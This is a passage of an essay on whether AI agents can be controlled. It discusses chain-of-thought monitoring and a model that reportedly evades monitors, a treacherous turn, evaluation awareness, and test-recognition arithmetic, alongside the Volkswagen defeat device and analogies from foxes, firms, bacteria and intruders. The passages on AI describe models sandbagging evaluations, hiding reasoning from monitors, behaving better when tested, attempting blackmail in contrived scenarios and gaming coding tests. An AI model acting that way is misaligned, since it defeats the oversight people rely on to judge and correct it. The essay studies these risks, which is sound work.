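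Monitoring works partly because hard problems force a model to write things down. A standard language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it produces the next piece of text. If a model can do 100 steps at a time and a problem needs 300, it has to spread the work over at least three pieces of text, writing down intermediate results and reading them back. The hidden calculation then affects something that the monitor can measure, as the leak did.

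Models don't need to write out their reasoning to solve easy problems, and a model's account of how it solved one may be wrong. In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a model's description of how it added numbers had little to do with how it had added them. Training can also make written reasoning less reliable. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

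Developers have known for some time that they might lose the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. Several OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this ability valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Reassuringly, OpenAI reported that in a set of tests called CoT-Control, reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought.

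### GPT-6 Astra

That reassurance weakened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a trade news site, reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage the testers had requested.

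OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to hide. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on LessWrong, quotes OpenAI reporting a decrease in its standard evaluations too, so the decrease also appeared in some tests where nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra scored significantly lower than Sol across most output lengths.

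OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but if the system that raised the flags relied on written reasoning, some of the improvement could come from Astra writing less that was incriminating.

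The same problem affects OpenAI's count of how often a model reasons about its graders or monitors. As revised on 9 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes clear that the count includes only reasoning the model writes down. A lower count could therefore mean that the model thinks about its monitors less or that it writes about them less.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped design, which passes an activation through the same layers more than once. In the earlier illustration, a model that looped three times could do all 300 steps before writing anything. The safety experts whom Fortune cites feared that other companies would copy and extend the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily claiming that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting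 organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year written reasoning will very probably no longer serve the purpose developers now rely on it for. The forecast rests on a short trend, and a monitor is still worth running even if it catches only models that make no effort to hide. OpenAI has extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. But it also concludes that developers need ways to inspect a model that do not depend on its chain of thought. Gurnee and colleagues' lens is an early example, but they tested it on models without a loop, so it may need changes to work on a looped one.

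This differs from the history of boilers and reactors, where instruments generally improved as the machines became more powerful, and making a boiler bigger did not make its water gauge harder to read. A change that makes a language model more capable or cheaper to run can make an existing instrument less useful, although developers can decide against such a change.

### Access without understanding

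Two AI researchers, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, argue that people underestimate how much control developers already have over their models. Developers choose all of a model's inputs. They can try thousands of prompts without earlier attempts affecting later ones. They set the training objective and the reward for each action, and can change the model's internal activity directly. After each experiment, they can restore the model to its exact earlier state and run another. Nobody has such access to an animal or a person, yet people train both with some success, so Pope and Belrose expect AI to be easier to control.

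They also argue that training should tend to remove a secret plan. The parts of the network that maintained the plan would not help the model score well, so training would repurpose them to improve the score.

Critics reply that access to all of a model's weights is of limited use to a developer who doesn't know which ones to change. Training changes whatever affects the score, but a model with an unwanted aim might score well precisely because doing so serves that aim. Training would then do little to remove the aim, just as three matching examples gave no reason to prefer one formula to another.

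Gurnee and colleagues' results partly support Pope and Belrose. Dehaene and Naccache, who study the human brain, write in their commentary that swapping one concept for another and watching the reasoning change "remains a dream for neuroscientists". The Anthropic team could also change a model's behaviour by changing the concepts active inside it. They trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when interrupted during a task and asked to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions, on reports about software bugs that an agent had invented. Its dishonesty score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the directions for ethical concepts that the training had strengthened, the score rose to 0.22, which suggests that those concepts produced most of the improvement.

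But the same experiments show that this understanding is incomplete. Even on simple factual questions chosen for the purpose, the swaps failed in at least 30% of trials, and the researchers cannot predict which tasks will use the part of the model that they can read. Full access makes it much easier to find out what the numbers mean, but it doesn't guarantee that developers will do so before they release the next model.

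Most people who use agents cannot inspect the model's activations. Nanda could repeat the experiments because Qwen's weights are public, but a company that uses Astra through OpenAI's service has to rely on OpenAI to inspect the model.

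## Systems that respond to how they are being controlled

A company that cannot inspect a model's activations has to judge the model by its behaviour, and developers who can inspect them still rely heavily on behaviour. This method is sound for a boiler, because a boiler does not behave better when an inspector is present, although its crew might. The Act of 1852 let inspectors put one safety valve out of the crew's reach, so that the crew could not change its setting when no inspector was there.

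The most serious objection to predicting the control of AI agents from the history of machines is that an agent may respond to being watched, as a boiler's crew might. The objection applies if an agent can detect signs that it is being tested or watched, if those signs change its behavior, and if people use its behavior under observation to predict what it will do elsewhere. Their predictions will then be biased in a consistent direction, and more observation of the same kind will not correct the bias. This can happen even if the agent is neither conscious nor hostile.

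Earlier technologies also had faults that nobody noticed for years. Leukaemia among radiologists is one example, but its rate would have been the same if somebody had started counting deaths earlier. Engineers who watch for failures and fix their causes can do so only when the failures occur where they are looking.

### The Lucas critique

Economists met a general form of this problem half a century ago. They had built statistical models of whole economies and used them to advise governments. The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a paper of 1976, argued that the models could not do that job. He wrote their common structure as

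y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is what the government does, ε is chance, and θ is a list of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare two policies, economists put each into the formula and looked at the results. The comparison is valid only if *F* and θ stay the same whichever policy the government chooses. But *F* and θ summarise the decisions of households and firms, which depend on their expectations. A new policy changes those expectations, so it changes *F* and θ.

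Lucas's main target was an apparent trade-off in which a government could buy lower unemployment with higher inflation. Suppose that only unexpected inflation affects unemployment:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose people have expected 2% inflation for years. In years when inflation is 4%, unemployment is 5%, and in years when inflation is zero, unemployment is 7%. An economist finds that unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation fits every year, and forecasts that steady inflation of 8% would bring unemployment down to 3%. The government tries it, people come to expect 8%, and unemployment goes back to 6%, its level when inflation was the 2% people expected.

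Household spending works in a similar way. On a theory that Lucas adopts, people spend a fraction *k* of the income they expect to last, but they cannot tell at once whether a rise will last. Their average response to a change in income is therefore

response = k × V(lasting) / (V(lasting) + V(temporary))

where *V* measures how much each kind of income has varied in the past. If *k* is 0.9 and temporary income has varied four times as much as lasting income, people spend 18 dollars of an extra hundred. If a government made all changes in income permanent, they would spend 90 once they had understood the new policy. Their preferences would be the same as before.

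Lucas accepted that the models forecast well from one year to the next. Forecasters kept re-estimating them, ignored data from before 1947, and corrected each new forecast by the size of recent errors, which let the models follow slow changes in people's behaviour. But he argued that this success was no evidence that the models could predict the effect of a new policy. A developer may likewise predict very well how an agent behaves while people approve each of its actions, and still know little about how it will behave once people stop approving them.

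The same mistake can make a safeguard look useless. Nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, where the US government stores gold. A statistician who looked only at the number of robberies would conclude that spending on guards made no difference, and might recommend dismissing them.

Lucas's argument shows that a relation can fail under a new policy, but only measurement can show by how much. It also suggests modeling the things that a change of policy does not change, such as people's preferences and resources. For an agent, the equivalent would be a reliable account of what it is trying to achieve, which interpretability researchers cannot yet supply.

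### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The people in Lucas's examples adapt to a policy without trying to deceive anybody. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an AI that might try to deceive people.

He tells a story in which AI systems gradually take over driving, factory work and some military tasks. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a drone kills civilians. Investigators trace such accidents to errors of judgement, so engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents. People conclude that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is", and good statistics support this. A research group then develops a more general AI that can improve itself. The researchers test it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and it behaves better as they make it more intelligent.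 When they let it out, it causes a catastrophe.

Anyone who had warned against this would have struggled to persuade people, because earlier alarmists had been wrong, the trend was clear, large industries depended on the technology, and the final tests were as good as they could be. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when the AI's behaviour changes. An AI with unwanted goals cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down. Once it is strong enough that they cannot stop it, it acts on its own goals.

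Suppose that before testing, researchers think there is an 80% chance that an AI is well behaved, a 10% chance that it has faults that tests would reveal, and a 10% chance that it will behave well only while it is weak. If it then passes every test, they can rule out the faults that tests would reveal. The chance that the AI is well behaved rises to 80/90, or about 89%, but the chance of a treacherous turn also rises, to about 11%. Further clean tests of the same kind do not change either figure, because both kinds of AI pass them.

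Bostrom warns against interpreting the idea too narrowly, since it can apply even to an AI that doesn't care about its own survival. If such an AI expected its programmers to give its successor similar goals, it might malfunction in a way that made them think they had learned something important, so that they would trust the next system more. This could undermine the method that made boilers safer, because investigators who study wreckage assume that no one has arranged it to mislead them.

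In another variant, the AI doesn't need to deceive anyone at first. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the best way to do this is to give useful answers and earn money. It later becomes capable enough to put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more reliably. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had a similar fault.

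Bostrom's story shows that a disaster can follow a long record of improving safety, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is. It also assumes that the AI learns to conceal its goals before people notice it acting on them, though a system that had only just become capable of deception would probably be bad at it. Developers who release many models of gradually increasing ability have a better chance of catching clumsy attempts at deception than the researchers in the story, who test one system and then release it. That helps only if the developers treat what they catch as a warning about the next model as well as a fault in the present one.

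### What a test score measures

A less dramatic AI can also have a misleading safety record. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10% of ordinary cases, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in all of those. If it behaves in the other 20% as it would in ordinary use, it will misbehave in only 2% of tests overall.

In 1,000 tests, it recognises 800 and misbehaves in none of them. It fails to recognise 200 and misbehaves in 20. The developer reports a misbehaviour rate of 2%, while customers experience a rate of 10%. If *m* is the rate in ordinary use and *r* is the proportion of tests that the system recognises, then

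test score = m × (1 − r)

Suppose the next version scores 1%. The developer would like to conclude that misbehaviour has halved, but several explanations fit:

| Misbehaviour in ordinary use | Tests recognised | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (old version) | 80% | 2% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% |
| 20% | 95% | 1% |

Running more tests does not help the developer choose between them. After 100,000 tests of the old version, the developer would know its score to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but the score would still be 2%. Recognition also weakens the evidence from 3,000 clean tests, which would otherwise support a failure rate below one in 1,000. If the system recognises 80% of the tests, they support only a rate below one in 200 in ordinary use, and if it recognises 99%, only a rate below one in ten.

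A developer who knew *r* could correct the score by dividing it by (1 − *r*). For the old version, this gives 2% ÷ 0.2, or 10%. But the correction becomes unreliable as recognition improves. If the score is 0.2% and the developer knows only that the system recognises between 97% and 99% of tests, the rate in ordinary use could be from about 7% to 20%.

Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. A model might treat an obviously artificial scenario as fiction and play the villain. If it did so in 5% of the tests it recognised, but misbehaved in only 1% of real cases, its score would be 4.2%. Most evaluators worry more about unsafe models that look safe, because developers don't delay the release of a system that looks safe.

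### The Volkswagen defeat device

Even a machine that doesn't adapt can behave differently during a test if people design it to. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them over five routes in California. They focused on nitrogen oxides, which are harmful air pollutants. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third met the limit except on hilly rural roads.

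The two worst cars had passed the official test, in which a car runs through a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. They emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre there, against a limit of about 0.043. The worst car emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory.

Thompson and colleagues had checked the cars for fault codes and found none. They began the road tests with warm engines, while the laboratory test includes a cold start. A cold engine is expected to emit more, so the road results should if anything have been lower. The researchers drew conclusions only about the three cars and did not accuse anybody of cheating. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015), from the university where they worked, identifies the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

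The cause was software known as a defeat device. It detected the conditions of an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only then, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. About 590,000 cars sold in the United States had this software, and some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit in ordinary driving. Volkswagen told regulators that the cars contained a second set of engine instructions intended to run only during certification tests (DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*).

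In 2014 Volkswagen told customers that a software update would fix faults behind their warranty claims. The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016) reports prosecutors' allegation that the update actually let the software use the angle of the steering wheel to detect tests more accurately. A car on rollers can reach motorway speed without anybody turning the wheel. This is a real example of the third row of the table, in which a system gets better at recognising tests but does not behave better in ordinary use.

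The Volkswagen case suggests that a system can mislead its inspectors without being intelligent. The car met the definition of a passive system because it responded to steering, speed and the other inputs according to fixed instructions. The strategy came from the people who wrote those instructions. Prosecutors called it a "calculated offense", according to the Los Angeles Times (2017), and Volkswagen's general counsel acknowledged that employees had deleted files even after the company admitted the cheating.

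The case also gives optimists a good argument. Researchers caught the software by measuring the cars' emissions in ordinary use, and the cars could not distinguish a drive with measuring equipment on board from any other drive. Volkswagen at first denied using a defeat device but admitted it in September 2015. It pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Within a week of its first notice to the company, EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices.

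But this took a long time. The earliest affected cars were 2009 models, and regulators were still approving repairs in July 2018. Regulators also had several advantages that AI evaluators may lack:

- Nitrogen oxides are a physical quantity with a legal limit, while nobody has an instrument that measures misbehaviour in a week of an agent's work.
- The software looked for a few fixed signs of a test. A language model can use anything in the text it receives, including details that the testers did not know were unusual.
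- Somebody had written the cheat, so investigators could find documents, question employees and punish the company. Training could produce the same pattern in a model without anyone intending it or knowing about it.

The nearest equivalent of the road test is to check a random sample of an agent's real work afterwards. If nothing marks the sampled tasks in advance, the agent cannot behave better on those tasks alone, and the system that scored 2% in tests would show its true rate of 10%. This works only if reviewers can recognise misbehaviour, and any harm will already have happened by the time they review the work.

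### Recognition, changed behaviour and hidden goals

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Reports of it often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a model recognises tests, that it behaves differently as a result, and that it hides a lasting goal.

There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which independent experts wrote for governments, concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. In system cards, the documents that report a new model's test results, developers describe models remarking that a situation looks like a test. Companies have also begun to treat this recognition as a risk in itself. Chin and colleagues note that Meta's safety framework lists awareness of evaluations, awareness of monitors, and selectively changing behaviour in response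 to a monitor among the abilities that could contribute to a loss of control.

Recognizing a test is not in itself a sign of bad intentions. Many tests are clumsy, and a model that understands text well should notice that a company's entire email archive consists of six messages about one scandal. A count of remarks about being tested, like the count in the Astra system card, misses whatever a model does not write down.

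To show that recognition changes behaviour, researchers must vary recognition while keeping the situation the same. Gurnee and colleagues came close to this when they removed Sonnet 4.5's directions for words connected with tests and fiction, after which it sometimes attempted blackmail. Removing those directions may have affected the model in other ways, so the experiment does not prove that recognition caused the whole difference. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI also found that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they recognised a test. There is evidence, then, that recognition changes behaviour, but it comes from a few models and situations, and nobody can yet give a general value for *r*.

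None of these results shows that a model has a lasting hidden goal. GPT-4o's bad answers about fishing trips, for instance, are little evidence that it had a hidden goal about fishing. The Volkswagen software changed its behaviour under test without wanting anything, and a model could acquire a similar habit if training had rewarded careful behaviour mostly in situations that looked like tests. Evidence for a hidden goal would have to show a model pursuing the same end in unrelated tasks, choosing when to reveal it, and giving up immediate rewards to protect it.

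The distinction affects which precautions make sense. Changed behaviour is enough to make a test score misleading, and developers can respond by testing under more realistic conditions and checking real work. A treacherous turn also requires persistent goals and the ability to judge when acting on them would succeed. If a model had both, its real work would also pass random checks until checking no longer mattered.

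### Contrived tests

Much of the evidence of strategic behaviour comes from scenarios that researchers designed to produce it. The researchers may tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs, leave a compromising email for it to find, or instruct it to hide. OpenAI said the same of its evidence that Astra could evade monitoring.

The reply is right that the rate of blackmail in one invented company is almost no evidence of the rate in real offices. Crash tests similarly show what happens when a car hits a wall, but not how often drivers hit walls.

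Such tests are still evidence of what a model can do. If a model could not evade a monitor even when told to, its operators could rely on the monitor without knowing much about the model's motives. Once the model can evade it, they have to rely on the model not trying to. Some agents have also misbehaved without such prompting, as in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, although those agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation, which is also an unusual setting.

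### Training strategic behaviour away

Developers can also train models to stop behaving strategically. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this training greatly reduced covert rule-breaking in their tests. But they found that the trained models recognised tests more often, which could explain part of the improvement.

Training can have both effects because it rewards a model for behaving well when developers check it. A model can earn that reward by behaving well everywhere or by getting better at recognising when it is being checked. Suppose training reduces the rate at which the system in the earlier example misbehaves in tests from 2% to 0.2%. If the system still recognises 80% of tests, its misbehaviour in ordinary use has fallen from 10% to 1%. If it now recognises 95%, misbehaviour in ordinary use has fallen only to 4%, and if it recognises 98%, the rate is still 10%.

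Training usually changes behaviour in situations somewhat beyond those it covers, and a network may learn good conduct more easily than good conduct combined with a detector for tests, so it would be odd to assume that a model behaves well only when tested. Volkswagen had a reason to build its detector, because full emissions control put more stress on parts of the car. Whether training favours a similar detector in a model depends on how often it rewards misbehaviour that nobody notices. This evidently happens quite often on coding tasks, given how many agents passed the visible tests without meeting the specification.

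### Help from other AI systems

People will have help from AI in controlling advanced AI. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that AI systems with long-term goals should be compared with people who are helped by AI systems with short-term ones. A short-term goal is something like designing a bridge or writing a program to a specification, where people can judge the result on its own merits, while a long-term goal is something like running a country or a company for ten years. They accept that an AI could have long-term goals. But to overpower people, AIs with such goals would also have to be far more useful in some important fields than any AI without them, and Barak and Edelman doubt that they would be.

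Their main reason is that the future gets harder to predict the further ahead you look, however intelligent you are. Elaborate weather models beat simple rules over a few days but lose most of their advantage over longer periods. They think leadership is similar. On Swedish army entrance tests, men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors scored 1.2 above. The executives earned three times as much, so companies were evidently paying for something other than test scores.

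They also argue that training on short tasks is unlikely to create long-term goals. They imagine an AI programmer that writes some of the tests for its own later work. It could accept a low mark now for writing a faulty test, then earn high marks later when its programs pass that test. But training that rewards each task separately does not favour this plan.

The Swedish figures are weak support. They cover a narrow range of human ability, and they show that companies choose leaders partly for qualities other than intelligence, which is compatible with intelligence also being a large advantage. The argument about training is more out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and they described reinforcement learning as having had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it widely on language models, and they sell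 agents that pursue goals over many steps. Barak and Edelman also concede in a footnote that training on short tasks might accidentally produce long-term goals.

Their proposal to use short-term AI systems to monitor other AI systems has held up better. An AI monitor can read every command an agent issues, which would take an impossible number of people, so it gives the controller much more of the variety that Ashby's law requires. If an agent misbehaves in 10% of tasks and a monitor catches nine cases in ten, misbehaviour goes undetected in 1% of tasks. A second, equally good monitor that makes unrelated mistakes reduces this to 0.1%. If both monitors come from the same developer and miss the same cases, it stays at 1%. Leveson similarly doubted that separate teams writing the same program would make unrelated mistakes. Developers must also test the monitors, and a monitor built on a language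 model might recognise those tests.

Barak and Edelman also point out that safety researchers have concentrated more on giving AI good goals than on prevention, such as using AI to help write software with mathematically provable security. Prevention would also protect against human criminals. It avoids much of the problem with test scores, because sound security measures restrict an agent whether or not it knows it is being tested. Operators lose that protection if they remove the measures because the agent has behaved well under them, when the measures may be the reason it behaved well.

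## The record with animals, organisations, microbes and computer intruders

People have long tried to control things that adapt to them, by breeding animals, running firms and governments, treating infections and keeping intruders out of computers. If AI agents do not belong with engines and reactors, these efforts are the best available evidence for *r*, the chance that people will control agents anyway. The results vary widely. Breeders produced a population of tame foxes within one scientist's career, while bacteria have evolved resistance to every major class of antibiotic.

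### Breeding tame foxes

Controlling a domestic animal means being able to keep, handle and breed it safely. Farmers did this for thousands of years without knowing about genes, because they only had to see how animals behaved and choose which ones to breed.

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959, in an experiment that Trut later led and described in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). He started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter offered each pup food by hand and tried to stroke it, once a month from the age of one month to six or seven months. The team graded each fox at maturity. The lowest class fled or bit, the middle class put up with handling, and the top class wagged their tails and whined for attention. By the 1990s the team was breeding from only 4% or 5% of the males and about 20%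 of the females. To rule out training as an explanation for the results, the team kept the foxes in cages and allowed them only brief contact with people.

In the sixth generation, some fox pups were so eager for human company that the team added a new top class, the "domesticated elite". These pups made up 2% of that generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut puts the share at 18% in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70% to 80% by 1999, when the team had bred about 45,000 foxes. Several foxes escaped for days at a time, but all of them came back.

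Breeders can roughly predict such progress with a short formula:

change in the next generation = h² × S

Here *S* is how far the chosen parents differ from the average, and h² is the share of the variation that parents pass on. Trut's team swapped newborn pups and embryos between mothers, and attributed about 35% of the variation in the foxes' defensive reactions to genes. If parents pass on all of that genetic share, and the chosen ones score 2 points above average for tameness, their pups will score about 0.7 points above average. Breeders don't need to know which genes are involved or what they do in the brain. *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes*, a 2007 study, notes that the molecular mechanisms behind the tameness of dogs were still unknown, at least 15,000 years after people began turning wolves into dogs.

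This is encouraging for AI developers, who also shape behaviour without understanding the mechanism. But a fox that stays calm when a stranger touches it is already doing what the breeder wants, and it doesn't know that the test decides whether it will have pups, whereas a language model may recognise that it is being tested.

### The foxes' head start

The ancestors of Belyaev's foxes had been farmed for about 70 years before his experiment, though popular accounts say he turned wild animals into pets in ten generations. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced his foxes to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where the first fox farm opened in 1887. Farmers there bred for fur, but they also had reason to prefer docile animals, because experts associated docility with larger litters. A photograph from 1922 shows a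 farm's promoter with a fox in his arms. Trut's article does state that the founders were tamer than wild foxes. Belyaev's team had much less success with wild river otters. Of the 50 they caught, only eight contributed to the next generation, and the team eventually gave up.

The critics also dispute whether selection for tameness caused the foxes' other changes. Trut reported white patches, floppy ears and curled tails from about the eighth generation on, and agreed with Belyaev that this selection had caused them. Lord and colleagues found that most of these traits had already appeared on the Canadian farms, and that chance can change a small population considerably. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but calls their criteria for such traits too restrictive. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological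 change in domesticated silver foxes* found that the skulls of wild and farmed foxes differ more than those of selected and unselected farmed foxes, which supports Lord and colleagues, though its small samples make the result preliminary. The dispute matters for AI control because it concerns whether selecting for one behaviour changes unrelated traits, as training on insecure code did in some language models.

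Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes inherit a difference in social behaviour, so the main result stands, but this control is limited. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 scientific opinion, explains that domestication mostly changes how easily something triggers a behaviour and leaves the motive unchanged. Domestic pigs still want to build nests, and junglefowl bred to be less afraid of people still want to perch and bathe in dust. Breeders have produced animals that tolerate people, but farmers rely on fences to control much of their other behaviour.

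Domesticated species are a biased sample, as surviving technologies are. Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large wild plant-eating mammals that people might have domesticated, of which they domesticated 14.

### Firms, auditors and agency costs

Economists call the people an organisation is meant to serve its principals, and those who act for them its agents (a usage much older than software agents). The principals have control if the organisation reliably does what they set it up to do. Agency costs are what the principals lose when agents steal, idle or make decisions to suit themselves, plus the cost of monitoring the agents.

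Audits and law reduce these costs by making misconduct a bad bet. If an employee can gain *g* by cheating, and auditors catch a fraction *p* of cheats, the penalty *F* deters him when

p × F > g

To deter someone who would gain 1,000 dollars and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed 10,000 dollars. Under competition, by contrast, customers leave a wasteful firm and its managers lose their jobs without anybody having to prove what they did wrong.

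In *An Outside View of AI Control*, Hanson argues that agency costs are bearable. Larger organisations lose a larger percentage to them, but usually save more than they lose. Suppose a small workshop makes a table for 100 dollars and wastes 10, while a large factory makes it for 60 and wastes 12. The factory is less well controlled, but its table is still cheaper. Hanson expects advanced software to be controlled as organisations are now, through law, property rights, constitutions and chains of command. People who share those institutions would get some protection from them, because a law that stops programs stealing from each other may also stop them stealing from people. He expects the main difficulty to be in broad jobs such as management, investment and government, where failures could ruin investors or put innocent people in jail. He concedes that such "local" harm will cover more and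 more of the world.

Hanson also admits that organisations can "drift out of control", still looking useful but working increasingly to keep themselves going. O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, treats this as the normal condition of large companies, which he calls "slow AIs", a phrase he takes from the novelist Charlie Stross. Executives and directors are supposed to restrain the company, but they hold stock options, so they profit from the conduct they ought to prevent. His clearest example is Purdue Pharma, which lobbied regulators to limit the planned warnings to doctors about OxyContin and marketed the drug as non-addictive. The company eventually faced consequences, but only after much of the damage was done.

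Hanson expects the people who start and join an organisation to suffer most when it goes wrong. Purdue is a difficult case for him because the patients it harmed had done neither. But O'Reilly lists failures without counting the companies that mostly obey the law, so his examples do not show that control of companies usually fails.

Figures on employee fraud suggest slow progress. The typical scheme ran for 18 months before detection in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2012 report and 12 months in its 2024 report. The association's estimate of the cost stayed at about 5% of a typical organisation's revenue.

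### Bacteria and antibiotics

Treating a bacterial infection with a drug selects for the bacteria that the drug cannot kill. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and a chance mutation has made one in ten million of them, or 100 cells, resistant to the drug. The drug kills all but one in a million of the others, leaving about 1,000, so resistant cells are now about 9% of the survivors. The immune system usually kills these survivors. If it does not, and the bacteria grow back to a billion, about 91 million will be resistant. After a second course of the same drug, nearly all the surviving bacteria will be resistant.

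Doctors can make drug resistance much less likely by giving two drugs at once. If resistance to each drug needs a separate mutation, found in one cell in ten million, only one cell in 100 trillion has both, and an infection of a billion cells will almost certainly contain none. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs for this reason. But many bacteria can pass genes to one another, and a single transfer may carry resistance to several drugs. A pair of AI monitors has the same weakness if both miss the same cases.

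Antibiotic resistance is still spreading. In 2023 one in six laboratory-confirmed infections did not respond to standard antibiotics, according to *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), an announcement from PAHO, the World Health Organization's office for the Americas. Between 2018 and 2023 resistance rose in more than 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug that WHO monitors, by an average of 5% to 15% a year. These figures are rough, because nearly half of all countries sent no data for 2023 and about half of those that did lacked reliable systems for producing it.

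The record looks less gloomy when measured by deaths. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (The Lancet, 2024) estimates how many people died of infections they would have survived if the usual drugs had worked. It puts the number at 1.06 million in 1990, 1.20 million in 2019 and 1.14 million in 2021. The world's population grew faster than deaths did, so the rate fell from 19.8 per 100,000 people in 1990 to 14.5 in 2021. Deaths fell by about 60% among children under five but rose by almost 90% among people over 70.

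The same study also separates the causes of change in a broader count, all deaths involving a resistant infection. Between 1990 and 2019, the spread of resistance alone would have added 675,000 deaths a year, and population growth and ageing about 2.5 million. But the death rate from sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, fell enough to remove 3.1 million, so the total rose only slightly. Vaccines, clean water and better care saved people even as the drugs became less effective. Judged by deaths per head, people gained control of the harm, although they became less able to meet the narrower goal of having drugs that reliably kill bacteria.

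The study forecasts that resistance itself will cause 1.91 million deaths in 2050. It estimates that better care and access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, while a steady supply of new drugs against one large group of bacteria could prevent 11.1 million. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the 92 million includes deaths from infections that are not resistant, but the gap is large.

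Governments have been slow to act on antimicrobial resistance. In WHO's 2026 survey, 173 countries had a national plan against it, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% had both funded and fully implemented theirs (NDTV's *World AMR Awareness Week*). Only 36% had a national laboratory able to test for resistance in all the microbes WHO monitors (The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns*). The foreword to *Implementing the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2026), a report from the World Organisation for Animal Health and its partners, says the world's response is too slow to contain the threat.

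Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. The virus lived only in humans, and the vaccine stopped people from catching it, so vaccination left it fewer and fewer hosts in which to adapt.

### Intruders and defenders

People who defend a computer network want it to do only what its owner permits, but their opponents study the defences. When security programs began to recognise malicious software by its exact contents, criminals altered each copy slightly. After banks began sending customers a code by phone, criminals set up false login pages that collected the code too.

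A computer intruder needs only one way in, but he then has to find what he wants and remove it without being detected. If a company has 100 possible ways in, and each holds with 99% reliability, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If finding and removing the data takes ten steps, each with a 30% risk of detection, the intruder finishes unnoticed only 0.7^10, or about 3%, of the time. Many defenders therefore assume that somebody will get in, and put much of their effort into finding him quickly.

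The security company Mandiant found that the median time intruders spent inside a network before anyone discovered them fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024, based on the cases it investigated. Defenders have improved by this measure, but part of the fall comes from criminals who lock a company's files and then announce themselves by demanding money, which doesn't reflect better defence. Meanwhile, the losses from internet crime that Americans reported to the FBI grew from about 1.1 billion dollars in 2015 to 16.6 billion in 2024, though much of this was fraud that involved no break-in, and people were also doing far more online.

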